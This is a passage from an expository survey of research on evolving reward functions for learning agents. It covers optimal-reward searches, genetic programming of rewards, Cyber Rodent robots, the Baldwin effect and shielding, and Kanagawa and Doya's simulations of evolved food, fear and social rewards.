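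In Singh and colleagues' view, the reward function captured the fact that food was in boxes, which was true in every world the agents might be born into. Each agent had to learn where the boxes were, because their positions varied from one life to another. Putting knowledge about how to find food into the reward goes against Sutton and Barto's advice to designers, which is to use the reward to express what they want achieved and never how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for anyone writing a reward by hand, because agents often learn to collect the rewards for subgoals without reaching the goal. A search can include hints about method more safely, because it discards any hint that lowers the final score.

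### A bird that could not see the worm

The second world was similar to the one in Sorg's planning experiment. A bird hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors, and each new worm appeared in a different corridor from the last. Here the corridors were the rows of a nine-square grid. Unlike Sorg's bird, which could always see the worm, this one could see it only when they were on the same square.

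This bird learned a model of its world by counting what had followed each action in each situation. At every step it worked out the best plan according to the model, and chose at random if several actions looked equally good. Its reward was a weighted sum of two parts. One was a reward of 1 for having just eaten. The other was a bonus of

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 if the bird took that action on the previous step, 0.5 if it took it two steps ago, and close to 1 if it hasn't taken it for a long time. Singh and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights and tested each reward function in 200 sampled worlds.

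| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its life, while a bird that got no reward for anything ate about sixty. The difference comes from what the bird's model can represent. Until the first bird eats a worm, it has never had a reward, so it rates all plans equally and wanders at random. If it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor, its model contains exactly one place where walking in has led to food.

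The next worm is in one of the other corridors. The bird's model can't represent this, because it predicts from the current observation alone, with no memory of where the bird has just been. So the bird steps back, walks into the top corridor again and finds nothing. Its estimate of the chance of a worm there might fall from 1 to a half, then to a third and a quarter, but it never reaches zero, and the model gives every other place a zero chance. The bird therefore keeps returning to the one corridor where no worm will appear until it has eaten elsewhere.

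Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food. A bird that moves at random does better because it never acts on the hallucination. The bird with the best reward has the same faulty model, but its bonus for doing something it hasn't done recently outweighs the reward it expects from the imaginary worm, so it searches the corridors in turn. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would eat only by accident when it reached a worm.

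The reward made up for only part of the bird's limitation. The best bird ate about once every 24 steps. Counting moves on the grid suggests a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat more than twice as often. As in Sorg's experiments, the researchers had chosen the bonus with the bird's limitation in mind. The search determined only the bonus's weight, which was nearly seven times the weight on eating.

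### Dissatisfaction as a reason to explore

When food was always available in the boxes world, the best fitness-based reward gave 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 for every hungry step. A simpler version that gave zero for hungry steps did far worse, although both rewarded only eating.

The small penalty works through the agent's estimates, which all start near zero. Whenever the agent tries an action and nothing good happens, the penalty pulls that estimate below zero, and actions that the agent hasn't tried yet look better by comparison. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, a penalty of 0.005 per step has the same effect as removing the penalty and starting every estimate at

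$$\frac{0.005}{1-0.99} = 0.5$$

The penalty is a shaping reward, as Ng, Harada and Russell define it, with the same potential in every state. By Wiewiora's result, it has the same effect as starting the agent with value estimates that are too high, which leads it to try everything until learning corrects them.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, studied a richer form of this dissatisfaction. They wanted to explain why people quickly get used to a better standard of living and keep comparing what they have with some other standard, since both habits seem to make people unhappy and distort their choices. They gave simulated agents a reward with three components: the task reward, the difference between that reward and what the agent had come to expect, and the difference between that reward and a fixed point of comparison. They scored the agents on task reward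 alone, so the other two components could raise the score only by improving the agents' behaviour.

Agents with the full mixture learned faster than agents with only the task reward and did better in a wide range of environments. Comparison gave them a reason to explore, and expectations made comparison more effective, particularly where rewards were rare or the environment changed. These agents were also less happy, in the sense that they experienced less reward even while collecting more from the task.

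A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent experiences the yield of a patch of ground minus a standard of 0.5. On a patch that yields 0.4 per step, it experiences −0.1 and moves on. If it then finds a patch that yields 0.6, it has reason to stay, but it experiences only 0.1 per step. An agent without the standard might have settled on the first patch, where it would be happier, experiencing 0.4 per step, but worse fed.

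The standard can also be too high. With a standard of 0.9, even the best patch falls short, so the agent keeps trying the others long after it has found the best one. Dubey and colleagues found that unchecked comparison lowered performance, as did an abundance of similar options. They suggest this may help explain why people become trapped in endless wanting.

Rayo and Becker derived the same human habits from limited perception, because a moving threshold makes small differences easier to notice. Their explanation works best when options are hard to tell apart, a condition in which Dubey and colleagues' agents had trouble. Dubey and colleagues' explanation requires an agent that still has something to find. Both explanations could be true of people, but an experiment that varied how alike the options were and how much remained unexplored might distinguish between them.

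### Rewards written as programs

Trying every candidate works only when there are few situations to reward. In the world of hunger and thirst, the reward depended on two yes-or-no facts. That made four situations and, with a coarse choice of values, 3,240 reward functions. If the reward could also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupied, there would be 144 situations and, with only three possible values for each, more than $10^{68}$ reward functions.

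In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) avoided this explosion by evolving the reward function as a short computer program. A program for this world might subtract 0.04 if the agent is thirsty and add 1 if it has just eaten, without listing all 144 situations. This method, genetic programming, works like a genetic algorithm whose genomes are programs. Niekum used PushGP, a system that can in principle express any computable function. To test a program, he gave it to learning agents as their reward function and measured how much they ate across worlds with food and water in different corners.

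With hunger and thirst as its only inputs, the best evolved program beat the best of the 3,240 reward functions from the exhaustive search, partly because evolution could use any number, while the earlier search had to pick from a short list. When Niekum also supplied the agent's position, evolution did worse until about the tenth generation and then slightly better. Position could be informative because food and water were always in corners, although which corners varied.

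In another test, Niekum added two or four inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, so selection could evidently find programs that ignored them. This goes a step beyond the foraging experiment, where every ingredient was included because someone expected it to help. A living population has no one to screen out irrelevant signals, and Niekum's search coped with a few. But four is a very small number, and the inputs still included hunger and thirst.

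In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say the search should be particularly useful when an agent may face any of a range of environments, when its environment may change during its life, or when its life may be short. William Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the improvement from evolved rewards looked slight but statistically significant in the unchanging environment, and larger when conditions changed or agents died young.

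The theory predicts this pattern, because an agent with plenty of time in a stable world has less need for a reward that makes up for its limits.

### Rewards for real robots

Training is slow on a physical robot, so a reward that speeds up learning is especially useful. Much of the work on evolving such rewards used the Cyber Rodent, a wheeled robot 22 centimetres long that looks a little like a rat. It has a camera, a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs, and an infrared port through which it can pass "genes" to another robot. Its builders wanted to study where reward systems come from by making machines that, like animals, have to survive and reproduce.

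In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved potential-based shaping rewards together with learning settings. A good potential is hard to choose by hand because it has to estimate how promising each situation is before the agent has learned anything.

Elfwing's doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), reports the results. One task was mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The best evolved combination improved early performance more than tenfold and reached a reliable policy more than 60 times faster. For a second task, finding battery packs, Elfwing evolved the combination in simulation and moved it to a real Cyber Rodent, which learned about as well as the simulated one. This is encouraging because a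 reward that exploited a quirk of the simulator would probably have failed on the real robot.

The settings evolved alongside the reward, so the reward's share of the gain is unclear, but the settings' evolved values give a hint. Random exploration fell almost to zero very early in evolution. The setting that controls how far credit for a reward passes back to earlier actions also ended up low. Elfwing suggests that good shaping rewards reduce the need to pass credit back. The same reasoning would explain the loss of exploration, since an agent that gets useful feedback at every step has less need to try actions at random.

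Evolution can also determine what a robot practises. In earlier designs for intrinsically motivated agents, a person usually listed the "salient events", such as a light coming on, that the agent would find interesting and learn to bring about. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, instead used evolution to determine which events served as internal rewards. These rewards trained a simulated robot in several skills, which it also learned to combine. The researchers also began to explore motivation based on how fast each skill was improving. The evolved rewards act as a curriculum, because the events matter only for the skills they teach.

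Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, evolved a reward in three physical Cyber Rodents, which shared a walled field of 6 by 5 metres with four obstacles and many battery packs. They fixed three extrinsic rewards, for avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and mating, which meant exchanging genes by infrared. Most designs would add an intrinsic bonus to these. Uchibe and Doya instead turned the extrinsic rewards into constraints, so that each robot learned to

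$$\text{maximise average intrinsic reward, while keeping each average extrinsic reward above a minimum.}$$

Evolution determined how the intrinsic reward depended on what the robot could see. In an earlier account of the method, Uchibe and Doya (2007) explain that a robot could mate once it satisfied some of the constraints, and that fitness values then determined how the two robots' genes combined. The robots evolved intrinsic rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which drew them towards both. After about 130 minutes, all three robots were foraging well enough to keep themselves running.

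Uchibe and Doya report that without the constraints, a robot just wandered around, however much intrinsic reward it collected. An attraction to batteries was therefore useful to a robot that already had to capture some, but it wasn't enough to sustain a robot alone. Singh and colleagues' best rewards worked without such constraints, and had to include a reward for eating because nothing else would have made the agent eat. Singh and colleagues add that treating extrinsic reward as a limit and intrinsic reward as the goal has no clear connection with what psychologists mean by these terms. A hungry animal does seem to want food, rather than to want something else as long as it gets a minimum of food.

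### Would evolution find these rewards by itself?

These experiments are good evidence about which rewards help which learner, at least when only the reward differs. For example, an experimenter can test the same bird with two different rewards and compare the number of worms it collects under each. The experiments are much weaker evidence that evolution would arrive at the better reward without an experimenter's help.

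Singh and colleagues' search could not get stuck at a local optimum because it tested 54,000 reward functions regardless of whether each improved on the last. They chose the values to test after trying various rewards in the boxes world, and they included the state of the boxes among the inputs so that a reward for playing with them was possible. They were open about these choices, since their aim was to learn what good rewards look like.

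Luck can distort the results of a search that proceeds by generations. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) evolved schedules for weighting three extra rewards, with weights that could rise and fall during training. One rewarded the agent for any action that changed its position, direction or load, another for visiting unfamiliar situations, and the third for being near the goal. Four different evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations of 12 candidates. To save time, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba trained one agent per candidate, always from the same random seed, which fixes the chance events in training, and then trained ten agents with each winning schedule, each from a different seed.

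In a small world where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, all four winning schedules beat the task reward alone, and the best averaged 0.744 against the task reward's 0.668. In a harder world with three rooms, one winner scored 0.902 against 0.871 for the task reward, another scored 0.755, and the other two each scored 0.266. Agents trained with those last two schedules failed completely on seven of the ten seeds. Fitness in that world had levelled off in the first batch of random candidates, so later generations added nothing. The searches had apparently kept schedules that happened to work with one seed.

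Natural populations have some protection against this because many individuals carry similar genes and live different lives. Engineers can get the same protection by training each candidate several times, but this takes a lot of compute. *R^2E*, the search in which a language model writes the rewards, trains its winner with five seeds, but only after the search has finished.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also compared the evolved schedules with the order in which human motives seem to mature. Babies first enjoy causing things to happen, then seek novelty, and adolescents are especially drawn to immediate rewards. The evolutionary search could have found this order, but in both worlds novelty dominated early in training. We can infer little about babies from this, because they must learn to control their bodies before they can seek novelty, but it is a reason not to assume that a search over rewards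 will reproduce what natural selection did.

The way a search produces new candidates matters too. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) compares three ways of proposing rewards for a small language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers led to 75.8% accuracy on the test questions. Proposing rewards at random and keeping the best raised this to 76.5%. Accuracy reached 77.2% when a large language model read the earlier scores and wrote new rewards, and 79.2% when the proposer was also trained on how well its rewards worked. Most of the gain thus came from informed proposals. Biological mutation is not informed in this way, so the newest reward searches, which rely heavily on language models, may provide even less evidence about unguided evolution than Niekum's programs did.

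These searches also depend on an external fitness score, as does the search over innate drives in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Another experiment in Elfwing's thesis is a partial exception. In it, simulated Cyber Rodents evolved shaping rewards and learning settings without an explicit fitness score. A robot could reproduce only by finding and mating with another, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy at the time. This population did about as well as one in which a central program ranked the robots, so ranking is not essential for evolving a useful reward, at least of this limited kind. Elfwing had already given the robots separate goals for foraging and mating, and the evolved rewards and settings helped them learn to achieve those goals.

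## Populations that inherit their rewards and live or die by them

A person wrote the robots' goals in Elfwing's mating experiment, but in other simulations agents inherit their goals from their parents as reward functions. Each agent learns from its reward function throughout its life and passes on a slightly altered copy if it reproduces.

### An evaluation network that never learns

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put agents in a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls to bump into and carnivores that hunted them. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move. The evaluation network used the same information to rate the agent's situation with a single number. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network changed during the agent's life.

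The agent learned from changes in the rating. If $E_t$ is the rating at step $t$, its reward was

$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

A move became more likely if the rating rose after it and less likely if the rating fell. If an agent inherits an evaluation network with a positive weight for nearby plants, each step towards a plant raises its rating, so it learns to approach plants even if its action network starts with no such tendency. An agent with a positive weight for carnivores would learn to approach them in the same way.

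This reward has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction, with the drive equal to minus the rating. Without discounting, a far-sighted agent would therefore maximize only its final rating. Ackley and Littman's agents avoid this problem because they adjust only the action they have just taken. Like the one-step agent in the box world, they need a reward that makes the next step attractive.

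An inherited reward function helps evolution use information that it otherwise could not. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, point out that selection works with one number per life, the number of offspring, while the agent's senses supply information throughout its life. This sensory information doesn't directly indicate how well the agent is doing, but evolution can turn it into a reward.

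A goal may also need fewer genes to encode than a behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world with agents that sense the nearest plant in each of four directions. Four positive weights in the evaluation network are enough to make plants attractive. An inborn tendency to walk towards plants takes eight weights with the right signs, because the action network uses two outputs together to encode the direction of each move.

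Learning also has drawbacks that an agent born with the right behaviour avoids. Nolfi and Floreano note that a learner performs badly until it has learned, and that it can learn the wrong thing if it happens to miss an important experience.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one, and with agents that had fixed random networks or moved at random. Populations that did both lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But they gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the experiment. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo chose values for the missing settings and ran 4,000 populations of each type, stopping any that survived 2,000 steps.

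| Type of population | Average survival (steps) | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

In both the new and the old results, populations did better with evolution and learning together than with either alone, and better with learning alone than with evolution alone. However, in the new results, adding inheritance to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, and populations with evolution alone died out sooner than ones that moved at random. Selection had little time to work, since half of the populations with both evolution and learning had died out by step 888.

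Replacing the agents' neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules made a larger difference in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's experiments. The rule-based populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone. Both averages are higher than that of the neural populations with evolution and learning. We therefore can't infer from a population's survival that it had good inherited goals, because it may just have had a good way of learning.

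### The Baldwin effect and shielding

Runs of 2,000 steps are much too short to test Ackley and Littman's best-known findings, which came from following one population for millions of steps. At first, the agents in this population had to learn to approach plants, using their evaluation networks. Much later, agents were born with this tendency in their action networks.

This is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that learning can guide evolution. The agents did not inherit what their parents had learned. But an agent that learns to eat plants can survive long enough to reproduce, and descendants born with a slight tendency towards plants spend less of their lives learning to eat them. Selection favours these descendants, so the behaviour gradually becomes inborn.

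Nolfi and Floreano illustrate the effect with a model that Hinton and Nowlan published in 1987. A network has 20 possible connections and benefits its owner only if all 20 are correctly present or absent. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible arrangements. A network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none, so nothing guides mutation and selection alone toward the correct arrangement.

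Now suppose a gene can also leave a connection open, so that the agent has to set it by trial and error during its life. An agent with 12 correct connections and 8 open ones has $2^8 = 256$ arrangements to try. A child with one more correct connection has 128, so it will usually find the right arrangement sooner and benefit from it for longer. Learning therefore lets evolution favor each additional correct connection, rather than only the complete set.

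Learned behaviour doesn't always become inborn. Nolfi and Floreano cite Mayley's finding that it does so more readily when learning carries a large fitness penalty, and when behaviours that are easy to reach by learning are also easy to reach by mutation. A robot vacuum cleaner that can learn the way to its charger in a minute would gain very little from being born knowing it.

When a behaviour becomes inborn, agents depend less on the reward that used to teach it. Mutations can then damage the reward without much effect on survival. Ackley and Littman used the term "shielding" for a related effect, in which a good inborn action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection.

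Suppose agents are born with a weight of −5 on moving towards carnivores, and a mutation then makes the evaluation network rate carnivores highly. Each time an agent steps towards a carnivore, the network's rating goes up and the weight rises by 0.01. The agent would need 500 such steps to lose its inborn caution, and it may not live long enough to take 50. The mutation therefore does almost no harm and can spread by chance. But if learning had more influence, perhaps because agents lived longer or had a higher learning rate, the descendants would start to approach carnivores.

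Ackley and Littman's population eventually died out. One population's history isn't enough to determine whether shielding played a part, but it does show that selection by birth and death can end in extinction. That can't happen in a search that always keeps its ten best robots. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that populations often can't go extinct in simulations that combine evolution with learning, even when the simulations are meant to model nature.

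Shielding also makes it risky to infer from an evolved reward what helped an agent's ancestors. A successful population might have a liking for carnivores even if approaching them was never useful. One way to check would be to give newborn agents random action networks, so that their behaviour depended on what they learned from their rewards.

### Networks that teach themselves

The self-teaching networks that Nolfi and Parisi introduced in 1993 inherit something closer to instructions than to an evaluation network's ratings of situations. Each network has two sets of outputs, both computed from the agent's sensory input. One set controls the agent's actions. The other, whose weights stay fixed for life, produces targets that the first set learns to match. The agent has no reward function, but its fixed teaching weights still bias its behaviour.

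Self-teaching has no obvious advantage, since evolution could have connected the teaching outputs directly to the agent's wheels. Nolfi and Parisi found that self-teaching networks did better than fixed ones at finding food, but Williams and Bounds found that simple fixed networks did better on a similar task.

In *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, Robinson and Bullinaria explain when self-teaching is useful. They used survival time as an explicit fitness function in a world where food appeared only in summer. An agent could eat the food it found or bury it for the winter. When agents could sense the season and their own energy level, self-teaching made no significant difference. A fixed network could bury food in summer and eat it in winter without learning.

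Robinson and Bullinaria then removed both senses and left the agents with only the direction and distance of the nearest food. An agent standing on food now received the same input in summer as in winter, so its behavior there could change only if its network changed. Agents with fixed networks always ate the food and died soon after the summer ended, at about 410 days. Self-teaching agents survived for about 450 days on average by burying food early in life and eating it later, but they could switch only once.

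In a third version, each weight had its own evolved learning rate. Agents switched between burying and eating many times and regularly reached the limit of 5,000 days, more than eight years in this world. The teaching weights were still fixed, but the weights they trained changed at different speeds, which could help agents track the time of year. Robinson and Bullinaria found that the details varied considerably between evolutionary runs.

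Learning can improve foraging even when the learning signal has nothing to do with food. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment in which agents learned during life to predict what their sensors would detect next, while the experimenters selected them for how much food they ate. Populations that learned to predict became better at finding food than populations that didn't learn. According to Nolfi and his colleagues, evolution had selected starting weights from which learning to predict also improved foraging.

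Harvey proposed a simpler explanation. Mutation moves a good network slightly away from its evolved weights, and learning almost anything tends to move it part of the way back. Nolfi tested this on agents from a population that had evolved without learning. When they learned to predict for the first time, they became worse at finding food, which goes against Harvey's explanation. An inherited learning signal may therefore help only agents whose ancestors evolved with it. If so, Singh and colleagues' point that the best reward depends on the agent seems to apply to an agent's inborn behaviour as well as to its planning and memory.

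Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, made a similar argument about motives in general. A learner needs an inborn way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, and this must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. In some of their simulations, the evolved motives were accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' behaviour. The motives also misrepresented the world systematically, which could be useful. Samuelson and Swinkels reached much the same conclusion about human tastes, which can compensate for errors in our beliefs.

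### Rewards for eating and moving

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, gave every newborn agent a random policy. This rules out shielding, because no inborn behaviour can make up for a bad reward. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it with the front of their bodies. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

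Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is the strength of its push. The agent inherits the two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, and keeps them for life. Kanagawa and Doya expected evolution to produce a positive weight for food, like the pleasure of eating, and a negative weight for movement, like fatigue.

Each item of food adds one unit of energy, while staying alive and pushing both use energy up. An agent of age $t$ with energy $e$ has the following chance of dying at each step:

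$$h(t,e) = \frac{\kappa}{1+\alpha_e \exp(\beta_e e)} + \alpha_t \exp(\beta_t t)$$

The first term gets smaller as the agent's energy rises. The second is the risk from ageing, which doubles about every 170,000 steps with the values Kanagawa and Doya chose. The chance of having a child rises with energy. A child has one parent. It receives 40% of the parent's energy and inherits the parent's two reward weights, with small random changes and an occasional large one.

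The rules for birth and death don't depend on reward. An agent with a large positive weight for movement could collect a lot of reward by rushing around until it starved, but it would leave few descendants.

Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times, each for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Each run started with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero. By the end, the weight for food was positive in almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. If chance alone had determined the direction in each run, all five would have come out positive one time in 32. Kanagawa and Doya also simulated mutation without selection, and the weights spread in every direction.

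The movement weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three. The positive weights are surprising, since moving uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for movement gives young agents something to learn from before they have eaten, but that it may hinder them once they have learned to find food.

The length of the agents' lives supports this explanation. Agents lived 6,310 steps on average and updated their policies only once every 1,024 steps, so the average agent had about six updates. A reward that got an agent moving before its first update could easily help it more than one that saved energy later. Moving and eating also don't conflict much in this world, because an agent that is pushing hard can steer towards food by pushing slightly harder on one side.

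Kanagawa and Doya then varied how easy food was to find. They changed the size of the area but kept the food supply the same, placed the food around the centre, or moved it from corner to corner as the agents ate it.

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,718 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than in the standard world |
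| Standard | 6,310 | Positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Food moves between corners | 6,794 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | Little change | Little change |
| Small | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |

Reward functions evolved little in the two worlds where agents lived longest. When food is easy to find, an agent with a poor reward function eats nearly as well as an agent with a good one, so selection only weakly favours the better function. Difficulty can't explain the result with moving food, since agents there lived about as long as in the standard world. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that learning matters more when food moves, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

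The world also couldn't be much harder than the standard one, so rewards evolved only in a fairly narrow range between plenty and extinction. Kanagawa and Doya varied the energy agents used to stay alive and to move, with ten runs for each setting, and chose a combination with which no population died out within about a million steps. Raising the energy needed to stay alive by half led to extinction in 30% of runs, and doubling it did so in 90%. Doubling the energy needed to move instead killed every population.

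Finally, Kanagawa and Doya added either food that gave a fifth as much energy or poison that took energy away. The weight for ordinary food stayed strongly positive. The weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs. They compare these varied weights to personal preferences and suggest that evolution tightly constrains only the most important reward.

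The amounts of food and poison help explain why a liking for poison could survive. The area could hold up to 120 food items and 40 poison items, and eating a poison item drained roughly half as much energy as a food item provided. When both were fully stocked, an agent that ate everything it touched would still gain more than half a unit of energy per item on average. Selection against this harmful liking may therefore have been weak.

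### Fear and company

Animals can't learn from being eaten. If the sight of a predator is going to change a prey animal's behaviour before its first fatal mistake, the animal needs an inborn reaction or an inborn reward that teaches one. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators to their earlier world to study how such a reward might evolve. Both species inherited rewards of the form

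$$r_t = w_{\text{eat}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\frac{|f_t|}{F} + 0.1\, w_{\text{prey}}\, s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\, w_{\text{pred}}\, s_{\text{pred}}$$

The first two terms are again for eating and moving, but the strength of the push, $|f_t|$, is now divided by its maximum, $F$. The new terms depend on how close the nearest visible prey and the nearest visible predator are, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (contact). In a prey animal, a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ counts as fear and a positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ as a liking for company.

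Suppose a prey animal has a weight of −20 for predators and +20 for eating. A predator with a closeness of 0.5 then reduces the prey's reward by $0.1 \times 20 \times 0.5 = 1$ at every step, and twenty steps of this cancel the reward from a meal. The prey doesn't need to be attacked to learn that some places and movements are bad.

This number only describes how the reward depends on a sensor, so "fear" is a loose name for it. The sensors cover 120 degrees in front of the animal, so it could avoid the penalty by turning its back on the predator and staying put. Whether a negative weight leads to escape depends on what the animal learns to do, so Kanagawa and Doya measured behaviour as well as weights.

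Kanagawa and Doya again ran the world five times, for about ten million steps each. The prey went through nearly 500 generations, while the predators, which reproduced much more slowly, went through only 47 to 59. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strong positive weight for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual fear less necessary.

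One run supports the idea that fear and company are alternative defences. Its prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. In one, most animals liked seeing predators and lived in larger groups. Animals in the other were more often alone and turned more sharply when a predator was near. The sociable lineage was more numerous at first, but the fearful one overtook it between eight and nine million steps. The other four runs also had both kinds of prey, in different proportions.

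The count of three fearful runs and two fearless ones may depend on when the runs ended. If Kanagawa and Doya had stopped this run after seven million steps, most of its prey would have belonged to the sociable lineage, and the count might have been two fearful and three fearless. Some runs may still have been changing when they ended.

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the size of the predators' mouths. A larger mouth let a predator catch prey over a wider angle. Prey that lived with these predators evolved stronger fear and a greater liking for company, which is the clearest evidence in the study that predation shaped the prey's rewards.

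Predators with small mouths evolved a high reward for eating, but in those with large mouths this reward was negative on average. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint may have kept the predators from wiping out their prey. In a run they analysed separately, predators with high rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the number of prey suddenly fell.

A simpler possibility is that the weight drifted below zero because it no longer mattered much. In the 2024 experiments, the reward for food hardly evolved when food was easy to get, and a large mouth makes prey easier to catch. Selection would also tend to work against restraint, because a greedy predator gets the whole benefit of each extra meal but shares the harm of scarce prey with every other predator. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding a few greedy predators to a restrained population and seeing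 whether their descendants took over.

More food for the prey didn't lead to more prey, because it mainly increased the number of predators. Predators were most common in the world with the most food, yet most prey there had a positive reward for seeing them. The number of predators alone therefore doesn't determine how much fear evolves. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the lack of extra fear in the world with the least food to its smaller number of predators, but this doesn't explain the result in the world with the most food.

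The result from the richest world is also uncertain because extinctions were so frequent there that Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs, compared with 5 of 6 in the poorest world. If some combinations of rewards make extinction more likely, the surviving runs will not be representative of what usually evolves.

Kanagawa and Doya's last experiment replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that fell into a pit lost ten units of energy, the equivalent of ten meals. They ran the experiment with seven seeds and reported the five runs in which the agents survived. In all five, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits.

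The agents seem to have liked pits because food accumulated around them. Agents that approached the pits ate more, and some survived three or four falls. The reward for seeing a pit resembles Singh and colleagues' reward for opening a box, although approaching pits also put the agents' survival at risk. Neither a pit nor a box is food, but both rewards helped agents find food in the world where they were selected.

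Kanagawa and Doya conclude that actively hunting predators were important for the evolution of fear. They may well be right, but pits differ from predators in several ways at once. Pits don't move, usually don't kill, don't multiply when they catch something, and have plenty of food nearby. Testing these differences separately, for example with deadlier pits or with food that never accumulates, would show which one prevented fear from evolving.

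### Chance, and the choices people made

Kanagawa and Doya changed only the random seed between runs of a given world, yet some rewards evolved differently. Someone who saw a single run could therefore be badly misled about what evolution tends to produce. Even five runs give only a rough estimate. If agents evolve a strong liking for movement in two of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion of such runs is about 5% to 85%.

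Runs can differ for more than one reason. The two defences against predators both seem to work, and Kanagawa and Doya think that being different from the majority can itself be an advantage. The liking for poison looks more like the result of weak selection. These explanations lead to different predictions. If a few fearful prey joined a sociable population, selection could favour them while they were rare, but an agent with an unusual taste that didn't affect its survival would have no advantage. More runs would show how often each outcome occurs, but not what caused it.

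Some outcomes depended much less on chance. Agents needed energy to survive and reproduce, and in the 2024 world food was their only source of it. Where food was hard to find, this made a positive reward for food nearly certain to evolve, about as certain as an explicit fitness function that counted meals would have made it. The rewards for movement, company and the sight of predators are more informative, because the rules did not favor one outcome so directly.

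Kanagawa and Doya also decided which rewards were possible. No mutation could give their agents a reward for having children, exploring new places or being near food without eating it. When fear evolved, selection determined the sign and size of a number that the researchers had already attached to the sight of predators. The experiments can therefore show when fear is useful, but not how an animal might evolve a reward for something that had never affected its rewards.

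Ackley and Littman left more to evolution, since every input to the evaluation network could affect the rating, including the agent's own health and energy. But the network had a single layer, so it just added up its weighted inputs. It could give higher ratings to plants and to having more energy, but it couldn't make plants attractive only to a hungry agent. These agents therefore couldn't evolve a reward in which the value of food depends on need, as Hull proposed.

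Kanagawa and Doya also chose the rules of birth and death, and in both studies they tuned them to keep the populations large enough to evolve. Their 2025 results leave out runs that ended in extinction. They didn't tune the rules to produce fear or a liking for movement, so the results are not circular. But we don't know how often an untuned world would support a population long enough for any of these rewards to evolve.

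## Polyworld, Avida and other worlds without a reward signal

Ackley and Littman's agents, like Kanagawa and Doya's, inherited reward functions and learned from them. In other artificial worlds, organisms have no reward function but still evolve to find food, stay near mates or follow trails. To decide whether these organisms have drives too, we have to look at how they behave, how they work inside and what the experimenter built in.

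### How Polyworld works

Polyworld is a flat simulated world where food grows at random and organisms made of coloured polygons eat, mate and fight. Yaeger wanted to find out whether complex survival behaviour could evolve there without anyone programming it in (*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, 1994).

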